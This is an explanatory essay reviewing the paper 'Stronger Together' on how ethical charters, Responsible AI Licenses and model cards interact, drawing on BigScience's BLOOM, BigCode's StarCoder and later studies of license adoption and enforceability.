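# "Stronger Together" (Pistilli et al., 2023): Ethical Charters, Licenses and Documentation in Open Machine Learning

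## What the paper argues: three kinds of compliance that depend on each other

*Stronger Together* is a paper on the governance of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which developers train a program on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Giada Pistilli, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Yacine Jernite and Margaret Mitchell wrote it at Hugging Face, which runs one of the largest platforms for sharing models and datasets. They published it at the 2023 meeting of FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They argue that ethics, law and computer science each supply something the other two need to hold people accountable for AI systems, and that people in these fields too often work apart.

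The authors come from all three fields. Muñoz Ferrandis is a lawyer, and Mitchell was lead author of the 2019 proposal for model cards, now the usual way to document a model. The biographical notes to *Social Context of LLMs*, an earlier article by Jernite, Ilić and colleagues (2022), describe Pistilli as an ethicist and doctoral candidate in philosophy, and Jernite as a researcher on the social and legal context of machine learning. That article covers the governance of BigScience, the open workshop that trained the language model BLOOM. BigScience is also the main case in *Stronger Together*. Because its authors helped build the tools it describes, *Stronger Together* is detailed but is not an outside evaluation.

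### The three tools

An ethical charter is a document in which a project's members state the values they commit to. It has no legal force of its own.

The most important legal tool here is the Responsible AI License, or RAIL. A permissive open-source license such as MIT or Apache 2.0 lets anyone use the software for any purpose and requires little more than attribution. A RAIL adds use restrictions, which are clauses that forbid particular uses. According to the RAIL initiative, which has promoted these licenses since 2019, anyone who modifies or repackages the licensed work must also follow the restrictions. An OpenRAIL is a RAIL that leaves people free to obtain, reuse and redistribute the model, subject to those restrictions.

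The standard form of technical documentation is the model card, a structured report that developers publish with a model. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) lists its sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

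People can attach all of these to what the paper calls an ML artifact, a stand-alone object such as a dataset or a trained model. Unlike the makers of a deployed system, the makers of an artifact often don't know how it will be used. Someone who downloads a language model may build a tutoring program or a spam generator, so the makers have to include any guidance with the files.

### Where each tool runs out

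Charters are too general to act on by themselves. A charter that commits its signatories to fairness, for example, does not specify which groups an engineer should test or how large a gap in error rates to accept. Law is more definite, but a practice can be lawful and still strike many people as wrong. Pistilli and colleagues give the example of image generators, whose developers scraped artists' work from the web and trained on it without the artists' consent. Artists could still object to the lack of consent even if a court found the practice lawful.

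US courts have not yet settled the legal half of the question for image generators. Bloomberg Law reported in *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) that in April 2026 a federal judge let most of Getty Images' suit against Stability AI go forward. Getty accuses the company of copying more than 12 million photographs without permission. In an older case, Andersen v. Stability AI, a group of visual artists is suing several makers of image generators. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies, gets pushed back* (2026) that the judge could decide issues without a trial at a hearing now set for 17 February 2027.

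Both the ethical and the legal judgment depend on technical facts. The paper's example is memorization, which happens when a trained model can reproduce items from its training data. A model that can reproduce a particular painting raises different questions from one that has learned only general habits of composition. This distinction has since become important in the Andersen case, where one of the artists' theories is that distributing the model amounts to distributing their works. NYU JIPEL, a law journal, reports that Judge Orrick allowed the theory to proceed but noted that it depended on whether the works were in some form inside the system.

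### Ought, shall and can

Pistilli and colleagues use "compliance" to mean conformity with an ethical, legal or technical norm, and they give each kind its own verb. Ethical compliance concerns how people *ought* to use a technology. Legal compliance concerns how they *shall* use it, "shall" being the word legal drafters use for obligations. Technical compliance concerns how they *can* use it, given what the model does well, badly or not at all.

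Suppose, for example, that volunteers train a speech recognizer for clinics. Their charter states that it should serve all patients equally well, and their license forbids running it on recordings made in secret. When they test it, they find that it mishears one word in twenty from some patients and one in five from patients with a different accent, so clinics can rely on it only for the first group. The volunteers need these results to tell whether they are keeping the charter's promise, and they would have had little reason to break the results down by accent if the charter hadn't made that promise.

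"Ought" and "shall" express norms, whereas "can" expresses a fact, and facts are not things to comply with. Engineers do follow technical norms, such as specifications and standards, but a model can meet its specification and still be unfit for clinical use, and an accurate, complete model card can describe a terrible model. The loose use of "compliance" does little damage to the argument, because ethicists and lawyers mostly need facts from engineers. But "technical compliance" should not reassure anyone about a model until they know what the model complies with.

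The paper's central diagram joins the tools with arrows, and each arrow is a way for one group's work to change another's:

- **Charter to license.** The volunteers' concern for patients becomes a clause, for example a ban on using transcripts to deny someone insurance.
- **Charter to documentation.** Having promised equal service, they now owe readers the error rates by accent.
- **Documentation to license.** A drafter who reads in the card that the model fails on children's voices can forbid its use on a pediatric ward.
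- **Documentation to regulation.** Lawmakers learn from published documentation what developers are able to measure, and so what a statute can sensibly ask for.
- **Regulation to documentation.** Once a statute is in force, it dictates what developers must document. Pistilli and colleagues had the EU's AI Act in view, which was then still a proposal.

The caption describes no arrow back to the charter, but Pistilli et al. say in the text that a project may revise its charter in light of the other tools. The version in the text is better. If the volunteers find that they can't get equal error rates with the recordings they have, they must either collect more recordings or promise something else, and a fixed charter would leave them with a promise they know to be false.

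### Where the values come from

The charter introduces the values that shape the rest of the scheme, so the argument needs an account of what values are. Pistilli and colleagues take theirs from the American pragmatist John Dewey, for whom values are, roughly, what people care about. Dewey's full view is more demanding. He distinguished prizing something, which is liking it and tending to act on that liking, from appraising it, which is asking whether it deserves to be prized given its drawbacks and consequences (*Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A charter that only lists what its members care about therefore leaves out the appraisal.

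"Stronger Together" also separates intrinsic values, which people hold as ends in themselves, from extrinsic values, which they hold as means to those ends. Its example is a system that is entirely transparent about collecting all of its users' data but still leaves them with no privacy. Transparency in this case is an extrinsic value, and a charter that lists it without naming the end it serves would allow such a system. This distinction is probably the most useful philosophy in the paper for someone drafting a charter, because they can test each value on the list by asking what it is for.

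Dewey's view fits awkwardly with the paper's appeal to intrinsic values. He rejected the notion of values that hold regardless of context, and argued that people settle means and ends together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a walker on the way to a lake who comes to a ditch, finds that the only log across it is dangerously narrow, and reasonably decides that the lake is not so attractive after all. The entry counts Dewey's argument among the challenges to intrinsic value as such, because if an end in one setting is a means in another, a timeless list of ends is a mistake. The paper can meet this objection if "intrinsic" means only "what this project, for now, treats as an end". But the project must then revisit its charter in light of practice, because on Dewey's view, finding out what a value requires people to give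 up is part of finding out whether to hold it.

"Stronger Together" draws its account of ethics and law from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, which divides ethics by its relation to existing rules. Hard ethics is what people draw on when they make new law or challenge old law; Floridi's examples include the dismantling of apartheid. Soft ethics covers the same ground but concerns what people should do over and above existing law. Floridi argues that complying with the law is necessary but insufficient, just as the rules of a game determine which moves are legal but not which are good. Both kinds of ethics presuppose feasibility, the principle that "ought implies can". The paper's third verb follows from that principle, since nobody can have a duty to make a model do what no model can do.

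A charter for an open model is mostly soft ethics. The license then gives legal form to commitments that go beyond the law, through private agreement rather than legislation, a step that Floridi's scheme does not describe. Floridi also holds that soft ethics suits only places where regulation is already morally good. He names the European Union as such a place and thinks that the United States still needs hard ethics. This matters for the paper because people download open models everywhere, including where the law that a charter builds on is weak or bad.

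The last philosophical debate that Pistilli and colleagues draw on is Ronald Dworkin's dispute with the legal positivists, which they use to support the view that law and values are inseparable. Their description of positivism differs from the standard one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* defines it as the thesis that the existence and content of law depend on social facts, such as what a parliament enacted or a court decided, and not on law's merits. Positivists do not hold that law is free of values or that values are unimportant to it. Dworkin argued that nobody can identify the law without moral argument, because the law is whatever follows from the reading of a society's legal practices that best justifies them. This is a much stronger claim than that values influence lawmakers.

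The paper doesn't need so strong a claim, and a reader who finds Dworkin unconvincing can still accept every link in the diagram. When a drafter copies a value from a charter into a license, the value is there because the drafter put it there, which is a social fact any positivist would accept. The scraping example doesn't support either side, since Dworkin also granted that law can be morally deficient.

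### A modest claim and a strong one

*Stronger Together* makes two claims about charters, licenses and documentation. The modest claim is that the people who write each tool need information from the people who write the others. The strong claim, reflected in the title, is that the three tools govern machine learning better when they are written together than when they are written apart. The paper provides much more evidence for the modest claim, which most of its examples illustrate.

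The modest claim is very hard to deny, and the Andersen litigation supports it from outside the authors' own projects, because a federal judge could not resolve a legal theory without knowing what was inside a model. If the artists' lawyers get that information, it will come through discovery rather than from a model card. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. The case shows that lawyers need technical facts, but it doesn't show that voluntary documentation is the way to supply them, or that a developer with something to lose would put the decisive fact in a card.

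To test the strong claim, one would want to compare projects that wrote the tools together with projects that wrote them separately, by counting harmful uses or checking how many downstream users kept to the terms. Pistilli and colleagues instead trace how the tools interacted in BigScience, in the RAIL initiative and in the drafting of the AI Act, and they call for research on effectiveness. Such research would be hard to do well, because a group that chooses to write a charter probably differs from other groups in many ways that also affect how people use its models.

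It is difficult to measure the effects of even one tool at a time. A literature review on AI documentation by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organization, covered 37 proposed methods and 21 empirical studies of impact and implementation (CDT, 2024). It described the ways documentation could improve governance, such as prompting developers to reflect on ethics, as "theoretical mechanisms". For licenses, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues that ways to track whether people obey use restrictions still have to be developed. Without them, a researcher testing the strong claim would be unable to measure adherence, one of the main outcomes.

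The paper also leaves the enforcement of licenses out of its scope. This is a legitimate limit, but it bears directly on the argument. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) argued for licenses that restrict use because such restrictions would be legally enforceable, unlike ethical guidelines. Enforceability is most of what distinguishes a legal obligation from an ethical one. If nobody ever enforces a use restriction, the license may still inform users and shame a few of them, but a charter can do that too. The interdependence that Pistilli and colleagues describe would then exist in principle but have little effect on what a model's users do.

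## The BigScience charter and how its values reached BLOOM's license and model card

BigScience, the paper's main case, trained a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. The project ran from May 2021 to July 2022. Volunteers did most of the work, and the French state provided the computing. The project grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the people who build and run Jean Zay, a national supercomputer with nearly 2,700 graphics processors. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the founders worried that companies were training most such models in private, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models could hurt most.

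More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki et al. could trace direct contributions to the released work from only 365 of them, in 38 countries, which is still a very large number for a machine-learning project. The organizers split the work among 10 groups at first and 30 by the end, on subjects from data sourcing to engineering to legal scholarship. BigScience never became a legal entity. This made it easier for volunteers with jobs in industry to join, but the project couldn't pay anyone, and Hugging Face often had to use its own resources to meet deadlines. Akiki et al. doubt that BigScience would have accomplished as much without that help.

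### How the participants wrote the charter

In a June 2022 article, Jernite and colleagues gave the charter three purposes. Contributors would commit to its values, working groups would use it as a "pivot" when drafting documents such as the license and the model card, and BigScience would use it to promote its values among other researchers. *Stronger Together* is mostly about the charter as a pivot.

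The drafters wanted people from many countries and disciplines to sign one document without first agreeing on a moral theory. They set aside virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology because they took these theories to aim at a unified definition of values. Instead they adopted value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values and none always outranks the rest. They combined it with the Confucian idea of harmony, in which confrontation between conflicting views leads to a balance. Their objection to the Western theories does not apply to every version of them. W. D. Ross, for example, was a deontologist who recognized several basic duties and refused to put them in a fixed order.

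Harmony was more useful as a procedure. Participants had a right to object, and they kept talking until they had dealt with every major objection. This is consensus rather than unanimity, since some people can still disagree at the end. In a few cases, discussion didn't settle the matter, and participants asked a core organizer to decide.

Drafting the charter took months of regular meetings, with written comments in between. People felt strongly about the definitions, and engagement picked up only once there was a first draft to argue over. The organizers sent out a questionnaire to adopt the final version. It reached contributors who had no time for ethical discussions, but Akiki et al. concede that it left less room for nuance. The process was bottom-up in that anyone could take part, but probably a much smaller group did the arguing and the rest approved the result.

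The charter has five intrinsic values (ends) and four extrinsic ones (means), each paired with one of the ends:

| Intrinsic value | What BigScience meant by it | Extrinsic value that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Acceptance, belonging and non-discrimination | Interdisciplinarity |
| Diversity | Different cultures, scientific fields and organizations take part | Multilingualism |
| Reproducibility | Other researchers can reproduce the results and conclusions | Transparency |
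| Openness | The scientific community can see the project's processes and results | Accessibility |
| Responsibility | Contributors answer, alone and together, for social and environmental effects | None |

Responsibility is the only end for which the charter lists no means. In practice, the license's use restrictions became the means.

Akiki et al. describe the intrinsic values as "unshakable" and the extrinsic ones as replaceable. On Dewey's view, both should stay open to revision. BigScience had little opportunity to revise either. It held its last workshop in May 2022 and released BLOOM in July, so most evidence of how people used the model could only arrive after the group that wrote the charter had begun to disperse.

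In January 2022, BigScience also held a week-long "hackathon" with New York University, where 30 legal scholars answered the working groups' questions about the law in nine jurisdictions. Jernite and colleagues wanted the answers partly to keep participants out of legal trouble, and partly to learn how different countries turn values like the charter's into rules.

### Two values on their way into the other documents

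*Stronger Together* traces reproducibility, one of the charter's values, to both the license and the model card. To repeat a result, a researcher needs permission to use the model and enough detail to set up the same experiment. The license lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute BLOOM if they keep to its restrictions. The card provides much of the experimental detail, including the fact that the developers trained BLOOM on 384 Nvidia A100 processors.

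This is the paper's clearest example, since neither the license nor the model card could replace the other. But even together, they only partly fulfill the charter's value of reproducibility. Training BLOOM again from scratch would require the same training data and hundreds of processors for nearly four months, which no license or card can provide. The documents do make it practical to check claims about the finished model, which is a narrower kind of reproducibility.

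Accessibility is a harder case because it brings two of the charter's ends, openness and responsibility, into conflict. Letting people download BLOOM freely serves openness, but some of them will want to use it to generate spam or harass someone. BigScience balanced the two by distributing BLOOM openly with restrictions on its use.

Getting from the charter to the license took more deliberation than "Stronger Together" suggests. According to Jernite and colleagues, BigScience first discussed a non-commercial license but dropped the idea because the drafters struggled to define commercial use, and because whether a use was commercial often mattered less to the risk of harm than other facts about it. Neither reason comes from the charter. A group with the same five values could have kept the non-commercial license, or released the model only to researchers who applied for it. The drafters could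 learn from the charter which considerations to weigh but not how much weight to give each, because a pluralist charter deliberately leaves its values unranked.

### Tracing a restriction back to its reason

The appendix to *Stronger Together* reprints the charter, the license and a shortened version of BLOOM's model card, which refer to one another. The charter leaves specific issues to the license and the card. In the license's preamble, BigScience describes the license as "informed by" both the charter and the model cards, and says that some of its restrictions are based on limitations described in the cards. The card directs readers to the license's Attachment A, which lists prohibited uses.

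Most people who download a model see its card and never open the license, so the card is the best place to tell them that restrictions exist. BigScience's maintainers later added a link from the card to an explanation of the license, in an edit titled *Add link to license article and FAQ*.

A cross-reference explains a restriction, though, only if the document it points to gives the reason. The license, for example, bans using BLOOM to provide medical advice or interpret medical results. In the model card, the developers put biomedical uses out of scope and warn that the model's output can look factual and still be wrong. That warning reflects the charter's commitment to responsibility. A doctor who reads all three documents can reconstruct the argument for the ban and also see its limits, since it depends on how reliable the model is. If a hospital retrained BLOOM and showed that the new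 version gave accurate advice, the argument would no longer hold, but the ban would still apply.

The duty to disclose machine-generated text is much harder to trace. Clause (e) of Attachment A forbids generating or spreading content "in any context" without a clear notice that a machine wrote it. The card lists unattributed content as a misuse but cites the license for this, and the license's drafters refer readers back to the card. The charter includes transparency as a means to reproducibility, which concerns BigScience's own work and not what users publish. Jernite and colleagues cite the draft EU AI Act as another influence on the restrictions. They mention Articles 5 and 6 and Annex III, which covered prohibited and high-risk systems, but the draft's duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine was in Article 52. Readers can only guess that the drafters wanted to prevent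 deception.

The missing reason mattered when a researcher objected to the clause on *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a public thread that Jernite opened. The researcher complained that it threatened the whole field of linguistic steganography, in which people hide secret messages inside ordinary-looking text. A growing number of them use language models to write that text. One purpose is to get messages past censors, and a notice that a machine wrote the text would draw attention to what the sender needs to hide.

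This is a good objection. There is a strong case for an exception if the clause is meant to protect readers from deception, because the person being fooled is the censor, but almost none if it is meant to keep all machine-written text identifiable. Someone from BigScience thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the point with other members, but the thread contains no further answer. BigScience's general-purpose license (2022), released that August for use with any model, kept the duty and extended it from text to other content such as images and code.

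Some risks in the model card did not become license restrictions. The card lists credit scoring as out of scope, and Annex III of the draft AI Act listed it as high-risk, but the license doesn't name it, though the clause on fully automated decisions might cover some cases. The drafters may have had a good reason to forbid medical advice by name and not credit scoring, but the charter, license and model card don't give one. A sentence explaining each restriction would have solved most of this problem.

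The preamble of the August license also no longer mentions the charter, though it does mention the model card. This makes sense for a license that other developers will attach to their own models, but they then adopt restrictions that BigScience chose partly for its own values, without the document that states those values.

### Are charters worth writing?

Pistilli and colleagues respond to Luke Munn's *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), a well-known attack on documents of this kind. Munn argued that AI ethics principles are too vague and contested to mean much, that the industry and education system around them largely ignore ethics, and that nobody enforces the principles. Pistilli and colleagues answer that a charter for one project differs from a list of principles for AI in general because its signatories know what they are building and who is building it, so they can turn a value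 into particular decisions.

That partly answers the charge of vagueness. "Diversity" means little as a principle for all of AI, but it bears on an actual decision in a project that is choosing which languages to train on. The argument is weaker against the charge that nobody enforces the principles. Inside BigScience, enforcement relied on discussion among colleagues, and outside the project it depends entirely on the license.

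BigScience took on extra work for the sake of its values, but the charter may have recorded those commitments more than it created them. Akiki et al. estimate that a far smaller group could have trained a multilingual model on an existing, filtered collection of web text. BigScience instead recruited widely and did much of its own data work. But its request for time on Jean Zay had named openness, inclusion and responsibility as driving values before anyone drafted the charter, so three of the charter's five intrinsic values were already guiding the project. The charter could still have helped newcomers and working groups apply those commitments, and *BLOOM* (2022), the project's paper on the model, describes it doing so throughout development.

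All of this evidence comes from participants. Pistilli and Jernite helped write both *Stronger Together* and the Akiki paper, so the two can't corroborate each other as independent accounts could. *Stronger Together* describes how the tools fit together, while Akiki et al. are more candid and discuss at length what went badly. For example, data governance should have come before the search for data, but the fixed dates for using the supercomputer forced the groups to do much of this work in parallel. In a survey at the end of the project, participants rated communication within their groups very positively and communication across groups much lower. Only 24 people replied, about 2% of those registered, so the survey is weak evidence. Still, the argument of *Stronger Together* depends on communication across groups, and participants seem to have found this hard even in a project designed to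 encourage it.

### Reception, and a second attempt at BigCode

Crossref, a registry that tracks references between scholarly publications, counted 16 citations of *Stronger Together* by April 2026. That is modest after three years, even though Crossref misses many citations in preprints. BigScience has had much more influence than the paper's framework. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, credits BigScience with pioneering norms for governance and licensing. *Aya Model* (2024), which presents another multilingual model from a global collaboration, cites Akiki et al. and praises BigScience as a precedent for open, participatory research. Other projects could admire how BigScience worked, or reuse its license, without writing a charter, license and model card designed to complement one another.

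The clearest uses of the framework come from projects closely connected to the paper. Hugging Face's multimodal group, which works on models that combine text with other media, wrote a project-specific charter, *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle*. An entry in an OECD catalogue, *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023), describes responsible AI licenses much as the paper does, as part of a wider system with model cards, ethical charters and coming regulation.

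Published criticism of charters, licenses or documentation individually is easier to find than criticism of their combined use, and some of it comes from people who worked on "Stronger Together". *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), which Jernite and Muñoz Ferrandis co-wrote, argues that responsible AI licenses need standard clauses because too many variants confuse users and weaken the licenses' impact, though it allows for custom restrictions in some fields, such as medicine. The case for standard clauses is hard to reconcile with a license that grows out of one project's charter. The more closely a license reflects one group's values, the less it will resemble other licenses, and a developer who combines models from five projects would have to read five different lists of restrictions.

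BigCode is the best test of whether the pattern repeats. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow announced it in September 2022 as an open collaboration, inspired by BigScience, to train models that write computer code. It had 675 participants by May 2023. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries et al., 2023) describes a steering committee that settled disputes as a last resort, a code of conduct that everyone had to follow, and a license with use restrictions. It mentions no ethical charter, but it partly serves as one by setting out three social concerns: the consent of the programmers whose code went into the training data, privacy, and software security.

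BigCode addressed its concern for consent with a software tool rather than a clause. The tool, "Am I in The Stack", let programmers check whether the training data included their code and ask for its removal. By the time the team processed the data for its main model, StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. Some of them objected that BigCode should have asked for permission first. The team also found that removal doesn't always work, because other people may already have copied the code elsewhere.

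License and documentation were linked more closely for StarCoder than for BLOOM, since anyone who shares a modified StarCoder must provide a model card at least as good as the original. Some of the reasons for the license's restrictions are also easier to trace. The license for BigCode's first model forbade using it to generate malware, and in the governance card Hughes and colleagues name malware as a hazard of code models and cite a published hazard analysis. A project can therefore connect a restriction to its reason without a separate charter, as long as somebody writes the reason down. Outside pressure also shaped the license. The OECD entry lists commercial companies' concerns among those BigCode's drafters set out to address, an influence that the paper's diagram leaves out.

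*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), on BigCode's next generation of models, presents the governance card as an example for later projects to follow. But BigCode has the same weakness as BigScience as a test of the framework. Muñoz Ferrandis and Jernite were on its core team and co-wrote the governance card, so BigCode shows that the people who developed this approach could reuse most of it, but doesn't show that others would choose to.

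## How the license works, and whether its restrictions travel

BigScience released the code behind BLOOM under Apache 2.0 and wrote a new license, dated May 2022, for the model. Much of the license, as reprinted in *Stronger Together*, reads like an ordinary open-source license, but it ends with a list of 13 forbidden uses and includes several paragraphs meant to keep those restrictions in force when the model is passed on.

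### What the license grants and forbids

The license lets users copy, modify, share and sublicense BLOOM worldwide for free. A separate patent grant lets them use the model even if a contributor holds a patent on some part of it. Users lose that grant if they sue someone for patent infringement over BLOOM. BigScience claims no rights in the text that BLOOM generates, but users are responsible for what they do with it.

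The copyright grant is "irrevocable", and no clause in the license ends it when someone breaks a restriction. But the grant is "subject to" the license's terms, so BigScience could argue that it never licensed a forbidden use.

The forbidden uses are in Attachment A. They fall into roughly four groups:

| Concern | Forbidden uses, with their clause letters |
|---|---|
| Unlawful or discriminatory use | Breaking any applicable law (a); harming or discriminating against people because of their social behavior or predicted personality (i); discriminating on legally protected grounds (k) |
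| Harm to particular people | Exploiting or harming minors (b); spreading personal information that can be used to harm someone (d); defamation and harassment (f); exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort its members' behavior harmfully (j) |
| Deception | Verifiably false information meant to harm others (c); machine-written text without a notice (e); impersonation (g) |
| High-stakes decisions | Fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights (h); medical advice and the interpretation of medical results (l); use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum (m) |

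The clauses differ in what BigScience would have to prove. Under (c), it would need to show that a user meant to harm someone. Under (k), a discriminatory effect is enough, even if the user didn't intend it. The medical ban in (l) applies regardless of intent or effect.

The restrictions also cover derivatives, which the license defines broadly. Derivatives include further-trained versions of BLOOM and separate models trained on BLOOM's output to perform like it, even if those models contain none of BLOOM's parameters.

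Under paragraph 7, the licensor reserves the right to restrict use of the model remotely when someone violates the license, and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can cut a customer off, but BigScience gave people the files and has no practical way to switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

### From BigScience to a help desk

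If a company fine-tunes BLOOM (trains it a little further) on old customer emails and publishes the result, it must pass on a copy of the license, keep the existing notices and mark the files it changed. Under paragraph 4.a, it must also include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement covers the new model, and tell recipients about them. The company can choose the remaining terms itself.

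A second developer now builds a help-desk application on the company's model and runs it as an online service. The license counts hosting as distribution, so this developer has the same duties, and under paragraph 5 must also require all users to comply. If everyone has met these duties, a shop that subscribes to the service has agreed, without ever dealing with BigScience, not to let the application reject legally valid refund claims with no human involved.

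Under an MIT license, these developers would only have had to keep the copyright and permission notices. The GPL, the best-known copyleft license, would have required anyone distributing a modified version to share it under the GPL too. An OpenRAIL falls between the two because developers must pass on its restrictions but can change the other terms.

### A license as a carrier of norms

Pistilli and colleagues describe a license as a way to spread norms, and they don't expect it to work mainly through the courts. Few programmers have studied the GPL closely, but most know roughly what it stands for, which is that people who receive shared code should share their improvements. The MIT license stands for doing what you like with the code and giving credit. Pistilli and colleagues hope that OpenRAILs will acquire a similar meaning, so that developers come to expect limits on a model's use that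 reflect what it can and can't do. They don't want every developer to forbid the same things.

That last point weakens the comparison, because the MIT license has the same terms every time. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* sorted 77 clauses from seven responsible AI licenses into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking, but only some covered military uses. For example, Meta's license for its Llama 2 language model forbids building weapons, while BLOOM's doesn't mention them. A developer therefore can't tell from the word "RAIL" which restrictions apply.

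BigCode's license likewise requires a model card to accompany the model when it is shared. Under paragraph 5.2(b), even people who share a model unchanged must keep the original card. A court might struggle to decide whether a modified model's card is as good as the original, but it could easily tell if a card was missing.

### How many developers use these licenses

Responsible AI licenses (RAILs) spread quickly at first. In September 2022, 209 model repositories on Hugging Face had a RAIL, about 1% of those with any license. By January 2024, 41,700 did, or 24%. Many were versions of popular models such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose license required people to keep the restrictions, so the count is a weaker measure of how many developers chose a RAIL themselves. RAILs ranked only fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

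*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* repeated the count in 2025. Of almost 650,000 licensed models, 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% had open-source licenses. That is about 79,000 restricted models, many more than in early 2024, but their share had halved. The paper describes this as growing adoption, which is true only of the number of models. The 2025 count groups together all licenses with use restrictions, while the earlier count listed Llama 2 repositories separately. Including those repositories raises the 2024 share to 26%, which makes the fall slightly steeper.

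Some prominent developers have moved away from use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek put them on its V3 model but released its R1 model under the MIT license. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found from Hugging Face's records that R1 then became the most downloaded of all models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The Allen Institute for AI dropped the use restrictions on its Dolma training dataset, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on Dolma under Apache 2.0.

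Stable Diffusion went from a license with restrictions to an open-source license and back, and in the 2025 survey Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama still came with lists of prohibited uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* suggests that developers hesitate over such clauses because nobody has standardized them or tested them in court.

### Do applications keep the restrictions?

A group at Queen's University in Canada has tested how much license information developers keep when they build applications on models. The first test, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), started with 9,112 models that had more than 20 likes on Hugging Face. The researchers searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python files that named these models, then analyzed each file to check that the program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This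 left 136,375 repositories, which they scanned for licenses.

They then sorted the licenses into categories, including a machine learning category for RAILs and similar licenses. When a model had a license in this category, the repository that used it also had one only 0.4% of the time. For copyleft licenses, the figure was 25.3%.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licenses from training datasets to models to applications. When a model had a machine-learning license, the application built on it also had one in 4.2% of cases, and most of the other applications had permissive licenses. Of the 321 StarCoder applications with a known license, 314 did not keep StarCoder's kind of license.

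The difference between 0.4% and 4.2% probably comes from differences between the samples, so it isn't good evidence of improvement. The later study could include only models whose developers had declared their training data, and most developers don't declare it. It also counted chains, so an application built on a model with ten declared datasets could count ten times, and a few well-connected models could change the result substantially. Jewitt and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers who disclose their data are more or less careful about licenses than others.

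Neither figure is a rate of proven violations. The license in a GitHub repository normally covers the developer's own code, and a program that loads a model by name may leave each user to download the weights from Hugging Face, which still displays the original license. Paragraph 4.a of BLOOM's license also lets a distributor put the restrictions in any type of legal agreement, including terms of service, which a scan of license files would miss. The researchers did not examine whether anyone used an application for a forbidden purpose.

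The number of "violations" also depends heavily on the rules a researcher applies. In the 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues counted a conflict whenever an application failed to carry forward the terms of a machine-learning license, and they found conflicts in 35.5% of the links between models and repositories. Under the rules behind the European Commission's Licensing Assistant, the figure was 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably object that those rules were developed for ordinary software and overlook use restrictions, but their own rule is a strict reading of what a license requires of an application.

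The studies do establish that notice of the restrictions gets lost. Someone who reads the license of one of those 314 StarCoder applications will usually see no sign that the model inside it comes with restrictions. This is a serious problem for the idea that licenses can spread norms, since people can't absorb a norm they never encounter.

Developers neglect permissive licenses as well as RAILs. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that only 4.2% of models labeled with the permissive licenses MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD included the full license text. Of the applications built on models that had both the text and a proper copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Developers did much better with their own applications, 74.2% of which had both.

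Pistilli and colleagues wrote that most market actors understand and respect the norms behind licenses like MIT and the GPL. When sharing models, however, developers mostly fail to meet even the small requirement of a permissive license. They seem to remember that the license lets them reuse the work but forget that it has conditions.

### Could anyone enforce them?

Courts have enforced open-source licenses, sometimes strictly. A Munich court enforced the GPL in 2004, and in Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008) a US appeals court allowed a copyright claim against someone who had ignored an open-source license's conditions. In 2023 a Milan court held that a company had retroactively lost its BSD license by breaking the terms, which made its sales an infringement. *Stronger Together* notes that in France a claimant must choose between a copyright claim and a contract claim.

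All of these cases concerned code that people had written. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights, the numbers that training produces, are probably not copyrightable in the United States. American copyright requires a human author, and developers choose the data and the training method but not the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes anything purely functional.

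Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights differ from compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also a long string of numbers that nobody can read. A compiler translates something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not translated from human-written text in the same way. This distinction seems right to a point, but when they wrote, no court had settled whether copyright protects weights.

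If they are right, the licensor can't enforce an open license in the usual way, by suing for copyright infringement. Someone who breaks the GPL loses permission to copy the program, and copying without permission is infringement. But nobody needs permission to copy something that copyright doesn't protect. The licensor would have to sue for breach of contract instead, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

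Paragraph 4.a seems intended to deal with this by making each distributor bind the next, but that makes the missing labels matter much more. In the help-desk example, if the company that fine-tuned BLOOM publishes its model under plain MIT terms, the application developer and the shop may never have agreed to any restriction. BigScience might have a claim against the company, but it would have a poor one against the shop, even if the shop misused the model.

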